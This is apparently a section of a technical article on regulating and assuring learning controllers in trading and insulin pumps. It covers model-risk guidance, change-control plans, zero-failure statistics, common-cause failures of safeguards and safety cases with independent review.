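US banks also had a standard for their algorithms, the 2011 model-risk guidance SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which two other banking regulators also issued.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that independent experts challenge a model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it as markets change. It also advises banks to consider risks that several models share, such as a common data source. For a trading desk, this means checking whether one faulty price feed could cause errors in several agents.

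The regulators say they won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it before validation, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. Medical device manufacturers, by contrast, must normally validate a device before selling it.

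It is also unclear whether SR 26-2 covers a learned trading policy. The guidance covers ordinary AI models but excludes generative and "agentic" AI, without defining "agentic". Reinforcement learning researchers use "agent" for any policy that acts, while the regulators may have meant systems built on language models. The guidance also defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, whereas a policy produces orders. A bank that wanted to avoid the guidance could use either argument. It is safer to assume that a policy needs at least as much checking as a price forecast, because it acts on its own output. The Federal Reserve expects banks to choose suitable controls for systems outside the guidance.

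### Policies that keep learning

| Rule | What prompts a new check | Fit with a policy that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation without a plan | Any change that could significantly affect safety | Poor, because each significant update needs an application |
| FDA change control plan | A change outside the plan | Good for occasional retraining, untested for constant learning |
| EU device law | A change that could affect safety or performance | Poor, unless the notified body agrees to the changes in advance |
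| AI Act | A substantial modification that the provider didn't specify in advance | Good on paper, but not yet in application for devices |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The yearly review of controls | Good, because the limits don't depend on the network, but nobody has to test the network |
| RTS 6 | A "substantial update", and the yearly assessment | Unclear, because the firm decides what is substantial |
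| SR 26-2 | The bank's own policy | Flexible, but not enforceable |

The gap in RTS 6 matters most for a trading agent. If its weights change slightly every night, a firm could argue that no single update is substantial, although after a year the agent may trade quite differently. Testing every update would be safer, but frequent updates also give the tests more chances to miss a fault. Suppose 1% of retrained networks have a serious fault and the tests catch 95% of those. A faulty network would then get through about once in 2,000 years with one update a year, but about once in eight years with 250. Reusing the same test data would increase the risk by favouring networks that pass by chance.

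One argument for stricter rules in trading is that a firm's errors can harm people outside it. Citigroup's error also hurt investors who sold while prices were briefly depressed, and they had no say in the bank's testing. A firm that assesses its own updates also has a reason to call them minor. The main argument against licensing each algorithm is that regulators have no realistic market in which to test it. A licence would mostly certify performance in a simulator, and after a six-month review the agent might face a different market from the one in its tests. If regulators favoured certain designs, more firms might also use similar agents that sell at the same time.

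Regulatory delay can keep better treatment from patients. If a retrained insulin policy added 5 percentage points of time in range, each user would lose about 220 hours in range during a six-month review. But a patient can't spread the risk across several pumps, and a death from low blood glucose, unlike a trading loss, can't be repaid. Early trials are also too small to rule out rare harms. These are good reasons to keep requiring authorisation before sale and to use change plans for improvements that the manufacturer can define and test.

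Trading regulators could borrow the change plan from medical regulators without licensing algorithms. A firm would state in advance how far a learning agent may change from its original version, which tests each update must pass, and when the agent must revert to its old weights. The regulator could inspect the plan and the test records instead of the network. The hard limits on orders would still apply to every version, because an unsafe one could pass its tests by chance.

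## How much assurance the evidence adds up to

A reviewer at a regulator or firm has to decide whether the proofs, simulations and trials together show that a controller is safe enough. The simplest evidence to assess is a record without failures, because its strength depends mainly on its length and on whether its parts are independent.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose each of n independent trials has a probability p of ending in a serious failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

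(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it for n above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication.

By this rule, 300 patient-years without a severe event support only the claim that such events happen less than once in 100 patient-years. Whether that is good enough depends on how often severe events happen with existing devices. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues studied 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 with type 1 diabetes, about half of whom used closed-loop systems. The last two columns below are calculated from the rates they reported.

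| Event | Rate per 100 patient-years on closed-loop systems | Expected in 300 patient-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe low glucose | 5.59 | 17 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Coma from low glucose | 0.62 | 2 | 16% |

If a new controller had no severe lows in 300 patient-years, it would clearly be doing better than these systems, provided its users were similar. Having no comas in that time would prove little, because an existing system would have a 16% chance of also having none.

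The study also shows why a reviewer has to check more than one harm. Comas were about a third less common with closed-loop systems than with pumps that don't adjust themselves, but ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid when the body lacks insulin, was 1.8 times as common. Patients weren't randomly assigned to a device, so even after statistical adjustment, some of the difference may be due to which patients used which device.

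Single trials are usually much smaller. *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children*, an extension study of the Omnipod 5, reports one severe low, a rate of 0.90 per 100 person-years, which implies about 111 person-years of use. With one event, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, compared with 3/n for no events, which gives 4.3 per 100 person-years. The investigators judged the event unrelated to the device because the user had requested a dose without eating and then vomited. Excluding the event would lower the bound to 2.7. People who don't know which controller a patient used should therefore decide which events count.

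At 95% confidence, ten years of daily trading (2,520 days) without a disaster rule out only disasters more frequent than about one in 840 trading days, or one every 3.3 years. Even this assumes that the days are independent. If an agent fails only in market crises and the ten years included two, the record contains only two relevant tests. Solving (1 − p)² = 0.05, where p is the probability of failure in a crisis, gives p = 78%, so the record is compatible with an agent that fails in three out of four crises.

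An upper bound can also mislead if a later calculation treats it as an estimate. After 300 patient-years without a coma, the bound is 1 coma per 100 patient-years, above the 0.62 for existing systems. A hospital that compared the two would reject the new controller only because it had a shorter record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this kind of caution can backfire, and recommend using all the available information along with its full uncertainty.

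### Failure rates too low to measure

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free period predicts. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A trading agent that has run for ten years without a failure has a 91% chance of running another year without one, but only a 50% chance of running another ten. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, a figure typical of requirements for airliners, a system would first need a billion failure-free hours. If someone is confident of such a low failure rate after a short test, most of that confidence must come from something other than the test, and a reviewer should ask what it is.

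A developer might cite a history of safe updates as evidence that the next one will be safe. Again assuming no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will succeed after n successes out of n at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after five safe retrainings, the sixth would have an 86% chance of being safe. They consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

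In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated test times for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly ever demonstrate such rates.

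Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. An insulin controller in a simulator fits this description. Three million simulated days without a severe low would support a rate below one in a million days. Those three million days involve 864 million decisions, and if each takes 0.1 seconds to simulate, 1,000 processors could finish in a day. But the result applies only to simulated patients. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a common cause of severe lows, running it for another day won't reduce that chance. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs have the same weakness.

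### When safeguards miss the same hazard

Developers can try to reach a low rate by combining safeguards. If a shield and a detector each miss one hazard in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard only once in 10,000. Now suppose that some misses have a shared cause that defeats both. If q is the chance that each safeguard misses a hazard and β is the share of those misses with a shared cause, the chance that both miss it is approximately

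βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 900. The shared cause accounts for over 90% of the total. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only to about one in 1,000, while halving β would lower it to about one in 1,700.

Safeguards can fail together even when they share no parts. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 90% of hazards are easy and each of two safeguards misses one in 1,000 of them, while 10% are hard and each safeguard misses 9% of those. Each safeguard misses about 1% of all hazards, but both miss about one in 1,200. For an insulin controller,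 the hard cases might be exercise soon after a fatty meal, which both a forecasting shield and a prediction-based detector could misjudge.

A developer also cannot easily confirm independence by testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the versions for 100 years and probably see no joint failure, but if they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 300. If the shield and detector were tested on 3,000 injected hazards and never both missed the same one, the result would support a joint miss rate below one in 1,000, but not below one in 10,000.

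The glucose sensor is the most obvious shared cause of failure in an insulin system. Suppose it reads 200 mg/dL when the true value is 80. The policy proposes more insulin, and the shield, using the earlier limit of (glucose − 70) / 50, allows 2.6 extra units, enough to lower glucose by 130 mg/dL. A detector that relies on the same steady reading may not flag anything, so one faulty sensor can cause the policy, the shield and the detector to fail together.

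Sensors can also read too low. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors did this, which could lead people to skip insulin or eat too much carbohydrate. By 7 January 2026 the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The notice doesn't mention automated controllers, but a controller using such readings would also withhold insulin, and a fallback that suspends delivery would worsen the problem. A finger-prick test can reveal the error because it doesn't use the sensor.

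In trading, a stale price feed can have the same effect. Barrentine's *Firm Fined for Reliance on Stale Market Data* describes a firm that sent 6,682 orders at prices out of line with the market because heavy message traffic had delayed its data. The firm had no process for checking whether its market snapshots were accurate. If an agent, its price limit and its detector all use the same stale snapshot, an order can be badly priced without any of them detecting it.

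Another US firm, Latour Trading, had a surveillance system that looked independent but checked the wrong data. The National Law Review reports that a programmer deleted code that seemed inefficient, not realising that this changed how orders reached exchanges. The surveillance tools missed the error because they examined the algorithm's orders before the software removed their routing codes. The SEC's *Latour Trading Charged With Market Structure Rule Violations* attributes more than 1.1 million trades at worse than the best available price mainly to this error. A trading firm's surveillance should therefore use the exchange's record of the orders it received.

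### A short safety case for the insulin controller

The table sketches a safety case for the running example. The top claim is that adults with type 1 diabetes who use a named pump and sensor have fewer than one severe low per 100 patient-years. The evidence is hypothetical, and a full case would need a matching argument about ketoacidosis.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the ways a severe low can happen | Hazard analysis with clinicians and pump users | No common hazard is missing |
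| No dose exceeds the limit on active insulin | Proof about the clamp's code | The glucose reading and the insulin count are right |
| Permitted doses don't add up to a severe low | Three million simulated days and a search for failures | Real patients respond as simulated ones do |
| After a fault, the pump suspends insulin in time | Injected faults with delayed alarms | The detector doesn't depend on the faulty part |
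| Users treat the lows that suspension can't prevent | Overnight alarm tests | Users respond at home as they did in the tests |
| The rate holds in real patients | 300 patient-years without a severe low | Later users are similar and the network's weights are unchanged |

The engineering argument fails if any of the first five sub-claims is false. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. The last row supports the top claim directly, so it still counts if one of the five is false.

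The sensor is the weakest link because the second and fourth rows both depend on it. Suppose that once in 50 patient-years a sensor reads far too high for several hours, and that one in five such episodes causes a severe low. These episodes alone would cause 0.4 severe lows per 100 patient-years, 40% of what the top claim allows. Verifying the network more thoroughly wouldn't change this figure, but a second sensor or a required finger-prick test before large corrections could.

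The case should also state how bad things could get if the main argument is wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) called such statements "backup claims" and argued that regulators are right to want them. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the rate of severe lows is at most 1 per 100 patient-years. The developers have also tested the pump with a network deliberately built to always request the largest dose, and can show that the clamp and the fallback keep the rate below 10 per 100. The expected rate is then at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per 100. Without the backup claim, the reviewer's remaining 10% doubt could include a controller that causes a severe low in every user every year, and the expected rate could be almost 11 per 100.

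### Confirmation bias and independent review

Critics argue that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to explain away evidence against it. The writers start from the claim that the controller is safe, and they often work for the company that wants to sell or use it. If a simulated day ends in a severe low, they may decide that the virtual patient was unrealistic, without questioning whether the days that went well were realistic. The table above is open to the same criticism. All of its evidence is favourable, and readers can't see from it whether a hazard was missed.

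Defenders reply that writers can state their doubts in the argument and have independent people test them. For the third row of the table, the team could record that exercise may lower glucose more in real users than in simulated ones, then agree on a test before seeing any data. For example, if glucose falls more than 20 mg/dL below the simulator's prediction in over 5% of exercise sessions, the simulated days no longer count as evidence for people who exercise.

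The separate verification team in AMLAS-RL did such a review and found failures in the delivery vehicle that the developers had missed. But it also repeated the developers' mistake of using an average to check a limit that applies to each mission. Reviewers with the same training can miss the same problems, so an insulin pump user or a clinician who treats severe low blood sugar may add more than another engineer.

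Independent review also has to continue after release. Hodge and colleagues stress that developers must maintain a safety case throughout a system's life and log any violation that would invalidate it. If the insulin controller's first severe low occurred after another 100 patient-years, the upper bound would become 4.7/400, or about 1.2 per 100 patient-years, and the patient data would no longer support the top claim. The company would have to weaken the claim or find and remove the cause. If it removed the cause by retraining the network, the count of patient-years without a severe low would start again from zero.
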